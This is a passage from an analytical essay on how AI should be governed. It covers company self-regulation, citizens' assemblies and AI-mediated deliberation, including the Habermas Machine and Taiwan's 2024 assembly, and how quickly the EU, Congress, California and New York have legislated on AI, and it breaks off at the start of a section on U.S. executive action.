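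Amodei defends developing AI by arguing that staying out would leave it to less careful developers or authoritarian governments, and that good practices spread. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this method but suspects some recruits name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. He also thinks even the best current practice is woefully inadequate.

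Anthropic has promised to give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, which would make broken promises easier to detect. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. But bank regulators can order a bank to change its practices, while an evaluator without legal authority can only report what it finds. Elon Musk has proposed, 凤凰网 reports, that leading companies test one another's models before release. Rivals would have a strong motive to find faults, but also a motive to exaggerate them.

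Competition puts pressure even on companies that intend to keep their promises. If a company two months ahead of its nearest rival stops for six weeks and the rival doesn't, its lead shrinks to about two weeks. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

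The companies have also asked for binding rules. OpenAI called for mandatory evaluations in June, saying that the world "needs more than voluntary commitments". Amodei wants required risk assessments, independent testing and a government able to block dangerous models, before release and while a company uses them internally. He signed the White House accord but called it only "a start". Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit, so the terms still need checking. But two of the leading companies say that they shouldn't make these decisions alone, which makes it hard to argue that legislators should defer to them because they know best.

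Whether companies or national executives make the decisions, the people who would live with the results have little say. Shareholders can vote out a company's directors, but a nurse whose hospital loses its computers to an AI attack can't. Presidents face elections, but foreigners can't vote in them, and secrecy can keep citizens from knowing what they are voting on. The Manhattan Project spent about $2 billion while only a few members of Congress knew its purpose, and most Americans learned of the bomb only after it had destroyed Hiroshima. Within a year, Congress passed a law putting atomic energy under a civilian commission, but the president and his advisers had already decided to build and use the bomb.

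## The case for rebuilding democratic decision-making with AI

If companies and presidents leave most people out of decisions about AI, one remedy is to include far more people. Several political theorists and technologists agree that legislatures handle AI slowly and sometimes badly. They think the solution is more democracy, and that AI can make it practical for large populations.

Proponents differ about how much to change. Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, would give much of politicians' work to ordinary people chosen by lot. She told Chwalisz, in an interview titled *Politics Without Politicians* after her book, that elections amount to "legitimate oligarchy" because they favour the wealthy, the well connected and people who want to rule. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Rewiring Democracy*, would keep elected legislatures and use AI to strengthen them. For example, they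 expect AI to help lawmakers write more complex laws and so defer less to the executive.

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and the economist Glen Weyl call their approach "plurality", meaning technology that helps people with different views to cooperate. The Harvard philosopher Danielle Allen favours it too. According to *A Time for Choosing*, from the university's Ash Center, she thinks people need political and economic power as well as a material safety net. She would not consider a generous payment from an automated economy enough, because it would leave citizens with no bargaining power.

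### Choosing decision-makers by lot

A citizens' assembly works a little like a jury. Organisers invite thousands of people at random, then draw members from those who accept so that the group matches the population in age, sex, region and so on. Members hear from experts, discuss the issue in small groups with trained facilitators, and vote on recommendations, often over several weekends. They don't need campaign donations, and an industry can't know years in advance whom to lobby.

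Assembly members are not a fully random sample, because people choose whether to respond to the invitation. For a 2024 assembly in Taiwan, organisers texted 200,000 mobile numbers and received 1,760 valid replies, fewer than one in a hundred, according to Participedia's *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (2024). The organisers could balance the final group by age, sex and region, but people who answer such a message are probably more interested in politics than those who don't.

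Most assemblies only advise. President Macron promised to send the proposals of France's climate convention to regulators, parliament or a referendum, but the convention's members did not have the final say. Landemore says the members decided against a referendum because they expected to lose, although polls found majority support for 13 of their 14 main proposals. In Michigan, by contrast, 13 ordinary voters drew the state's electoral maps because an amendment to the state constitution had given them the power. Landemore also wants members to control how an assembly is run. For a Connecticut assembly on property taxes in 2026, she and the other organisers planned to give up their votes partway through and let the citizens choose the experts and the timetable.

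Even a powerful assembly involves very few people. The political scientist James Fishkin describes a "trilemma" between including everyone, treating them equally and having them think carefully. Elections achieve the first two, and assemblies the last two. Advocates hope AI can ease this conflict by doing work that would otherwise take many facilitators. It can translate between participants and summarise thousands of comments. A program called Polis groups people by how they vote on one another's statements, then shows which statements all the groups support. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that AI helped the city of Fort Collins, Colorado, analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land.

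### Finding common ground by machine

The best-known experiment is the "Habermas Machine", which researchers mostly at Google DeepMind named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in Britain, usually in groups of five. It works like this:

1. Each member privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
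2. One language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, judging by what that person wrote.
4. The system combines the predictions as a ranked-choice election would, and shows the group the leading drafts.
5. Members rank these and criticise the winner, and the system writes new versions for them to rank.

In 75 of the groups, an extra participant acted as a mediator and earned a bonus for writing statements that the group preferred. Members chose the AI's statement over the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had some training but weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the system would beat an experienced diplomat.

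Groups also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split three to two scores 20 and a group split four to one scores 60. Average agreement rose by about 8 points. One person changing sides in a group of five usually adds 40 points, so the rise is equivalent to one extra person joining the majority in every five discussions. People who only read one another's opinions did not move closer together. But groups converged about as much when they preferred the human mediator's statement, which suggests that the quality of the mediation matters more than whether a human or an AI provides it.

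The researchers then ran a virtual assembly of 200 people representative of the British population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%, while opinion on Brexit didn't change. Unlike a normal assembly, this one had no expert testimony, and the system doesn't check facts, so a group could agree on something false. The assembly was an experiment and didn't inform any government decision.

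The system treated minorities well in these small groups. Minority opinions made up 29% of the total and received 29% of the weight in the first statements, then 36% after the critiques. This might not hold for a city. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables in clusters of ten. People could then inspect the statements at every level. But if one person at each table held the same unpopular view, all 100 statements could leave it out, even though 100 people held it.

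Weinberg, who studies public engagement at Carnegie California, has the same concern about automated summaries in general. He imagines 10,000 comments on a transport plan, 200 of them about its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood, which a summary groups under "community impact". He proposes that organisers show participants how the AI classified their comments and let them correct the summary before officials receive it. He would also bar any tool that loses rare views more often than human summarisers do.

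Agreement may be the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that Habermas never meant discussion to aim at consensus, and that a system built to maximise it may undermine people's freedom to argue. This matters for AI policy because some disputes come from conflicting interests rather than misunderstanding. A worker who expects to lose her wages to AI and a shareholder who expects to profit from it may understand each other perfectly. The 2026 proposal partly answers the objection, since a mediator could report where a group agrees and where it remains divided, and leave the remaining disagreements to a vote.

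People may also refuse to take part. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, cites a study in which participants were less willing to join a discussion run by AI, especially if they already distrusted the technology. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that faster mediation doesn't save participants time, because they still have to read, write and come back. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. Landemore is willing to experiment with this, but thinks people who delegated everything would lose the ability to understand the decisions and end up in "blind deference to an AI".

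### Taiwan's assembly and the law that followed

Advocates cite Taiwan most often because a binding law came soon after its online assembly, in which 447 people met in 44 groups on March 23, 2024. The official topic was "information integrity", meaning how large platforms should deal with false and AI-generated content. Tang describes the assembly as a response to fraudulent advertisements, many using faked videos of famous people. The software managed speaking time, encouraged quiet members to speak and produced transcripts. Tang stresses that AI only facilitated the discussion.

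Tang says more than 85% of the participants were happy with the resulting bundle of policies. The survey shows similar levels of support for individual proposals, but most of that support existed before the deliberation. The table combines Participedia's account with ministry results quoted in a Japanese note, *2024/3台湾の熟義でプラットフォームに責任を求める声は減少している*.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
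| Platforms should bear the main responsibility for information integrity | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| Government should heavily fine platforms that harm it by misusing AI | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| Platforms should use new technology to identify AI-generated content | about 86% | 89% |

An ordinary poll would have found nearly the same support. The assembly added evidence that the support persisted after an afternoon of argument, which may reassure a nervous legislator.

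The cabinet approved an anti-fraud bill 47 days later, on May 9. The legislature passed it on July 12 (Chung 2024, *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading*). The law requires online advertising platforms and other businesses to take measures against fraud, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (*Taiwan*). Tang describes this as going from "broad listening to law in two months", though the anti-fraud law took nearly four months.

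Tang also says that the assembly's show of public will convinced parliament. This is possible because the governing party lacked a majority and needed opposition votes. But the government had been working on fraud since well before the assembly. Taiwan's Ministry of Justice dates the national anti-fraud strategy to July 2022 and says that the government had recently amended five other laws to fight fraud. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, in *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, claims only that the results "correspond" to the draft law. The assembly had no binding power, and it most likely helped a popular bill along.

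The law seems to have worked. In *United Against Fraud* (2026), the ministry reports that the investment scam advertisements it detects fell from a peak of 77,484 a week in 2024 to about 388 in June 2026. Measuring from the worst week exaggerates the improvement, and the public has reported more than a million suspected scams on a website the ministry also runs. Still, a bad starting week is unlikely to explain a fall of more than 99%.

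### Letting the public write an AI's rules

Citizens can also try to influence a model directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI system should follow. Participants used Polis to propose statements and vote on one another's. The researchers turned only the statements with support across opinion groups into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model.

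*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) compares a model trained on the public's principles with one trained on Anthropic's own constitution. About half of the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's, and the rest put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. The paper reports that the model trained on the public's principles was about as capable as the other and showed less bias in a test of social stereotypes.

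Anthropic later added a principle about disability to the constitution of its commercial models, so the exercise had some effect on a real product, but the company chose what to adopt. In Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, the political scientist Henry Farrell objects that a similar OpenAI proposal is non-binding unless the company decides otherwise. He argues that real democracy involves people struggling over power and resources. The 1,000 Americans helped decide how a chatbot should answer, but had no say in whether Anthropic should build a stronger one or who should receive the profits.

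In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that wider participation is desirable and would rather improve existing institutions. He argues that many decisions about AI don't need special democratic approval any more than other business decisions do, and that participation duplicates the work of legislatures, courts and regulators that already answer to voters. Participation also takes time and money, which favors people who have plenty of both. He adds that a majority can overlook an injustice as easily as an expert can.

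The objection about time is strong, given how few Taiwanese replied to the text message, although paying participants and selecting them by lot help. The objection about duplication is stronger for some decisions than others. A public vote on the design of a medical device would add little to what a competent regulator does. But no regulator decides what values a general-purpose chatbot should express, and many people would be alarmed if one did, so the main alternative to public participation is the company's own judgement.

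### Who runs the tools

Weinberg is hopeful about AI in public deliberation and thinks adequate tools already exist. But he thinks parliaments, local governments and electoral commissions mostly lack the staff to buy or check them properly. They write vague specifications, suppliers interpret these loosely, and officials often waive their right to audit the software. No international standard exists for these tools, although one exists for election technology. The shortage of state capacity that slows AI regulation could therefore also keep governments from using AI well in public deliberation.

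California is now testing this on AI policy itself. Its Engaged California programme began with a pilot on recovery from the 2025 Los Angeles fires, and in May 2026 the state opened a discussion of AI to all residents (Office of Governor Newsom, *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, 2026). Participants advise the legislature and governor, who make the decisions. A new state law is meant to make the programme last, but under AB 2103, the bill to establish it, part of the work depends on funding from the legislature, according to CalMatters.

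*AI and Democracy* (George and Klaus, 2026) reports that the programme has used Anthropic's Claude, among other tools, to make sense of what people wrote. If officials used Claude in the same way on comments about AI policy, they would be learning what the public wants through a tool built by a company with a great deal at stake. The state could audit the summaries for slant if it had people able to do so.

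Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Four Ways AI Is Being Used to Strengthen Democracies Worldwide*, would avoid this by having public bodies build their own models. Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre have released one, Apertus, with open data and code. In late 2025 it was about a year behind the leading corporate models, which is probably good enough for sorting comments. But public ownership doesn't guarantee accuracy. More than 150,000 people used a chatbot that students in Munich built to explain party platforms within four months of its release, but researchers studying such tools before the 2025 German election found bias and invented information.

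AI also helps people who want to get around deliberation. Landemore's preferred system combines assemblies with referendums, according to *Of civic love and the beauty of the lot* (Pope, 2026). The political scientist David Altman warns that campaigners already use AI to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters, and he fears a system "more plebiscitary than deliberative", as quoted in Journal of Democracy's *AI's Democracy Dilemma*. Collecting signatures used to show that a proposal had volunteers or at least serious money behind it. As AI makes collecting them cheaper, signatures become weaker evidence of public demand, much as machine-written comments can mislead an agency that asks for opinions.

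Altman's warning is a stronger argument against referendums than against assemblies, and an assembly could even help voters judge ballot measures. In 2010 Oregon began convening small panels of randomly selected voters to study ballot measures and write a page of findings for the official voters' guide. The panels don't stop a misleading measure from reaching the ballot, but they give voters something to read that the campaigns didn't write.

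### Whether any of this is faster

The Habermas Machine writes a statement in seconds, while human mediators took several minutes. This saves a modest amount of time in a discussion of about 15 minutes, but makes almost no difference to a law that takes three years to make. Most of the delay comes before and after deliberation, while officials prepare a bill and veto players decide whether to block it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues give the example of the American system for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and advocates helped redesign it, and the new rules changed who received a transplant, but the process took 20 years.

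Making institutions more efficient can also bring them more work. Brazil's courts have used AI widely since at least 2019, and in 2025 the supreme court's backlog fell to its lowest level in 33 years. Lawyers use AI too, and Sanders and Schneier report that new cases have risen by nearly 40% in five years. They see some benefit in this, because suing the government is one way for citizens to hold it to account. A legislature that invited AI-assisted comments on every bill might also see its workload grow.

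Landemore isn't sure that democracy should hurry. At the French climate convention, she first thought the early sessions were making no progress. She later concluded that members had been learning to trust one another, and that introducing AI before they had done so would not have been productive. That is a good reason to let an assembly meet over several weekends, but a weaker reason for a government to wait months before responding.

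These methods could save a lot of time by breaking a deadlock. If legislators are holding back because they misjudge what voters will accept, an assembly can correct them, as it may have done in Taiwan. But it can't sway a committee chair who knows what voters want but prefers to please the industry. To overcome that resistance, citizens need formal power, such as a right to put a proposal to a vote or a deadline by which the government must answer.

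The evidence that deliberation improves decisions is encouraging but indirect. Participants in Taiwan answered more factual questions correctly after deliberating, and groups using the Habermas Machine preferred statements that took account of their criticisms. Neither result shows that deliberation led to better laws. So far AI has mostly made it easier to advise governments, while the Michigan voters who drew binding district maps got their authority from a constitutional amendment.

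## Can legislatures act in time?

The people who hold these views disagree about several things that evidence can help settle. They disagree about whether legislatures can act quickly enough, what happens when presidents act without them, and whether public agencies can carry out what either decides. They also disagree about how far industry money shapes the rules, whether AI is already damaging democratic politics, and whether democracies share gains more widely than other governments.

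Speed is the easiest to check, because legislatures keep dated records.

### The European Union's AI Act

In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act. The Commission's *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021) called it the "first-ever legal framework" on AI. The draft banned a few uses of AI, put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring, and required little of chatbots beyond telling people they were dealing with an AI. It did not address general-purpose models, as Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2023) points out, and OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months after the proposal.

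| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 June 2023 | The European Parliament approves its version, with new rules for general-purpose models |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models begin |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI |
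| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can start enforcing the duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties on most high-risk uses begin |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI in regulated products begin |

The EU's AI Act took 39 months to enter into force. *Europe's A.I. Act enters the final stretch* (Meyer, 2023) reports that lawmakers had to "scramble to modernize" the bill halfway through. In 36 months, the length of task that AI can finish grows by a factor of 50 to 5,000, depending on which of METR's doubling times one uses.

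But a faster legislature would have produced a worse law. If Parliament and the national governments had approved the draft within eighteen months, the law would have had no rules for the models that now cause the most concern. The Berkman Klein Center considers it fortunate that Parliament was still deliberating when ChatGPT appeared. The EU could have amended an early law, though, and it has since amended this one quickly.

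### What the Omnibus postponed

The Digital Omnibus, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed the Act before some of its main duties had begun. It delayed three things:

- **High-risk uses.** Rules for AI in areas such as employment, education and border control move from August 2026 to December 2027.
- **Regulated products.** Rules for high-risk AI built into products such as lifts and toys move from August 2027 to August 2028.
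- **Marks on AI-generated content.** Companies whose systems were on the market before August 2, 2026 had until December 2 to add marks that software can detect, according to the FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

The lawmakers' stated reason is that Europe was not ready. The bodies that write the technical standards companies need to show compliance were late, and many countries had been slow to set up the authorities that would check it. According to the regulation's preamble, applying the rules anyway would have raised costs without justification. In *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, the Commission also presents the Omnibus as part of an effort to make Europe more competitive. Missing standards explain the delays well, but they don't explain why the Omnibus also relaxed a duty on companies to make sure their staff understand AI, so critics who call it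 deregulation are partly right.

The Omnibus passed much faster than the original Act. Parliament and the national governments agreed on it less than six months after the Commission proposed it, notes Fazlioglu, a researcher at the privacy association IAPP. It entered into force less than three months later. The same institutions had taken more than three years to pass the original Act, and each could still block legislation when the Omnibus came before them.

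The deadline probably made the difference. Without a new law, the high-risk rules would have applied on August 2, 2026, with no standards to follow, and few governments or companies wanted that. The Omnibus took effect six days before the deadline. Relaxing rules also tends to be easier than imposing them, but lawmakers used the same bill to ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Public anger in early 2026 about such images from xAI's chatbot Grok must have helped.

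### What Europe has begun to enforce

The Omnibus did not change the rules for general-purpose models. Developers must document how they build these models, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce risks such as large cyberattacks and loss of human control. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Since that date, chatbots have also had to tell users that they are not talking to a human.

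The AI Office can demand information, test a model and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or have a model withdrawn. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", meaning private talks with the company's engineers and lawyers.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received them (GRIP, *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*). In September a Commission spokesman said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). "Fully enforced"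 was an exaggeration, since the high-risk rules won't apply for another year or more.

Europe therefore had a law covering frontier models before the security incidents of summer 2026, but it did not prevent them. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* notes that the AI Office first used its powers weeks after a series of incidents at large AI laboratories. For the previous year, developers had been required to reduce such risks, but the Commission could not punish them for failing to do so.

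### What Congress has passed and rejected

The United States Congress can also legislate on AI within a year. The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced it in June 2024 with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill ran out of time in the House that year. They reintroduced it in January 2025, and it passed the Senate without objection and the House by 409 votes to 2. President Trump signed it that May. As of its August 2026 update, it was the only enacted law in the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list kept by the law firm Steptoe.

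Congress has had less success with broader questions. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of Trump's main tax and spending bill. Supporters said that fifty sets of rules would burden American companies and help China. Seventeen Republican governors joined many Democrats in objecting that it would stop states from protecting their residents. Congress had no rules of its own to offer instead. On July 1 the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz, who had championed the idea, voted for removal once he knew he had lost. Still, the bill needed only a simple majority, so the moratorium failed for lack of support, not because a minority blocked it. Later that year House leaders tried to attach pre-emption to the annual defence bill and failed again.

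In June 2026, three Republicans and three Democrats in the House published a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, the act would override state laws on the development of AI models, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). In return, large frontier developers would have to plan for risks before releasing a new model and report serious safety incidents to the federal government. The sponsors called the 269-page draft the start of a conversation. The White House was sceptical of any bill with strict requirements for companies.

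By September senators were alarmed enough to offer many bills. The Republican John Kennedy announced one for an AI "kill switch", Josh Hawley had a safety bill, and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence (Stanciuc 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). None had a date for a vote, though Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders to schedule one on their bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

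### How one senator can stop a bill

On September 29, 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his AI safety bill by unanimous consent. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office, and the bill went no further (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). A single objection also stopped Kennedy's bill that month.

The Senate usually passes a contested bill in stages. A committee amends and approves it, and the majority leader schedules it for the floor. Then 60 of the 100 senators must vote to end debate before a simple majority can pass it. Determined opponents can use up a week or more of the Senate's time. The Senate can skip these stages by unanimous consent. A senator asks the chamber to treat the bill as passed, and if nobody objects, it passes in minutes. The Senate handles much of its routine business this way.

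An objection blocks passage by unanimous consent, but the Senate can still take up the bill through its ordinary process, so Cruz alone did not prevent the Senate from regulating AI. Warner and Brian Schatz had introduced their bill only five days earlier, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). The bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and fine companies up to $250,000 a day for each violation. Warner could not seriously have expected 99 colleagues to accept that within a week, and part of his purpose was probably to make an opponent object in public.

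Cruz had more power over the ordinary route because he chairs the Commerce Committee, which handles most AI bills, and decides which bills it votes on. He had been negotiating a safety bill with Klobuchar, his partner on the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, report that the talks had reached a standstill. Cruz said he was frustrated and wanted to go ahead, but that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reports that the senators disagreed over how far the bill should go.

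Congress then left to campaign. On the day Cruz objected, President Trump and the leading AI companies had signed a voluntary accord, which did not need a vote. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by January 3, 2027, when the new Congress begins, will expire, and its sponsors will have to start again.

### Faster laws in California and New York

Two states passed laws on frontier models while Congress was debating whether to allow such laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, less than nine months after it was introduced, and it took effect the following January. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or notify the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Those with revenue above $500 million must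 also publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law protects employees who report such dangers, and fines can reach $1 million per violation.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act took a little over nine months to become law. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that made it much more like California's law. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. After sponsoring the bill in the Assembly, Alex Bores became a target of AI industry spending.

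These states had an advantage over Congress because Democrats controlled the governorship and both chambers in each, but the governor's veto was still a serious threat in both. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a tougher California bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. He objected that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. California took almost 20 months from the introduction of SB 1047 to pass a law, which mostly requires companies to disclose information. Disclosure is useful to a public that knows little about the models, but it doesn't give the state the power to block one.

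Both laws are also exposed to the pacing problem. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, SB 53 will not cover those models until the legislature changes that threshold. California's technology department must recommend updates every year, but the legislature would still have to act on them.

Congress could override California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The three-year pre-emption in the Great American AI Act would probably cover most of both laws, since they regulate how companies develop models. But state laws can also push Congress to act. Axios describes a pattern in which a company releases a frighteningly powerful model, officials rush to respond, states advance laws, and those laws prompt a new effort to write a federal standard. Companies that would rather have no regulation may still prefer one federal law to fifty state ones.

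### What Congress does in an emergency

Congress has occasionally passed enormous laws in days. The table compares how long several laws took from their first proposal to final approval.

| Law | First proposed | Final approval | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pandemic relief (CARES Act) | March 2020 | March 2020 | 8 days |
| US bank rescue | September 2008 | October 2008 | 13 days |
| EU Digital Omnibus on AI | November 2025 | July 2026 | under 8 months |
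| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | under 9 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | over 9 months |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | June 2024 | May 2025 | 11 months |
| US financial reform (Dodd-Frank Act) | June 2009 | July 2010 | 13 months |
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | May 2024 | 37 months |

Congress nearly failed to pass the 2008 bank rescue. On September 29, two weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the House rejected a $700 billion plan by 228 votes to 205. The Dow Jones index fell by about 7% that day. Four days later, the House passed a revised version by 263 to 171. Congress had the same rules and members, but enough of those members had now seen how much damage doing nothing might cause.

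The pandemic law passed the Senate by 96 votes to 0. House leaders hoped to approve it by voice vote so that members wouldn't have to return to Washington during an outbreak. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, said he would demand a recorded vote, which would require a majority of members to be present. So members drove and flew back, and the House passed the bill by voice vote that day over his protest. A lone objector could make members return, but he couldn't block the bill once a majority was there.

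These laws are a poor model for regulating AI, though, because they mostly handed out money. Congress gave the Treasury broad discretion over the bank rescue. Officials had asked for money to buy bad mortgage assets, but within two weeks they were buying shares in banks instead. Some of the pandemic money was poorly targeted. The economist David Autor and colleagues (2022) estimated that only 23% to 34% of the money from the Paycheck Protection Program, which gave forgivable loans to small businesses, went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs.

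Writing lasting rules for banks was much slower. President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act 22 months after Lehman's collapse, and regulators then spent years writing the detailed rules it called for. That pace is probably a better guide to how quickly Congress would regulate AI companies after a disaster. It is also a reason not to wait for one, particularly if the disaster is an engineered disease or a model that nobody can withdraw from use.

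### Slowness, disagreement or veto points

Legislative procedure can't be the main reason that Congress has no general AI law. Under the same procedure, Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 11 months and the CARES Act in eight days. Procedure adds delays, such as the long break before an election, but sponsors can plan around them when they have the votes. If AI compresses a century of progress into a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, even a law that takes nine months to pass would arrive after the equivalent of seven and a half years of change. Progress has not yet been that fast outside a few fields such as mathematics and programming.

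Disagreement among lawmakers explains more of the delay. They are "all over the map" on AI, even within their own parties (Touchberry 2026, *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*). Sanders and other progressives want to ban AI that exceeds human abilities (Wu 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*), while the president's allies mostly want companies to police themselves. Opponents of regulation can block federal rules, and defenders of state authority can block bills that would pre-empt state laws. Both sides can tolerate the result for now, so neither has much reason to compromise.

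In 2011 Congress tried to make agreement on reducing the federal deficit easier by removing its veto points. It gave the task to a joint committee of six Republicans and six Democrats, and both chambers would have had to vote on the committee's plan by simple majority, without amendments. If the committee failed, automatic spending cuts meant to be unacceptable to both parties would follow. The committee failed anyway, and most of the cuts eventually happened. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants a similar joint committee for AI. The 2011 failure is a discouraging precedent, although the parties are less firmly divided over AI than they were over taxes.

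Veto points still matter because they determine how much disagreement it takes to stop a law. No single one of the EU's 27 governments could block the AI Act, which needed only a majority in Parliament and the support of 55% of the governments, representing 65% of the population. An American bill needs a willing committee chair, floor time from the majority leader, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the support of the House and the president. A bill that 55 senators support can die without a vote. Nobody outside the Senate can tell whether 55 senators would support something like Warner's bill or only 35, because the leaders have not held a vote and an objection to unanimous consent records only one name.

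Disagreement is probably the main obstacle in Washington. Veto points turn it into inaction, where a system with fewer of them might have produced a law that a narrow majority could accept. In Europe, the AI Act's delays now come mostly after the legislature has finished, while standards bodies and national authorities catch up.

Changing what happens when Congress fails to agree could do more than speeding up its procedures, which would do little as long as so many members can tolerate having no law. A deadline worked for the Omnibus because nearly everyone disliked the rules that would otherwise have applied. The 2011 deadline failed because enough members found the spending cuts bearable. State laws already put some of this pressure on AI companies and their allies in Congress. A federal law that cancelled those state laws before setting its own rules would remove that pressure.

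## What happens when the executive acts without new law?

Congress passed no law on frontier models in 2026, yet federal officials decided when the public could use some of them. They did this through voluntary agreements, powers that Congress had granted for other purposes, and sometimes simple requests.

The main trigger was Mythos, a model Anthropic announced on April 7 that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that an early version found more than 10,000 critical flaws in open-source software in one month. It also quotes the director of the CIA, who called the emerging abilities of frontier AI "akin to digital nuclear weapons".

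### A voluntary review

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. Officials and developers then choose the partners together. The stated aim is defensive. A bank or power company with early access could repair its software before attackers had the same tool.

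An earlier draft gave the government 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on May 21 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026). A president can revise an executive order without publishing a draft and responding to public comments, which agencies normally have to do when they write regulations.

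Some officials had compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The final text states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. Officials therefore can't cite that section as their authority for requiring a licence, but they keep whatever powers they already had. The Commerce Department used one of those existing powers ten days later.

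### Eighteen days of export controls

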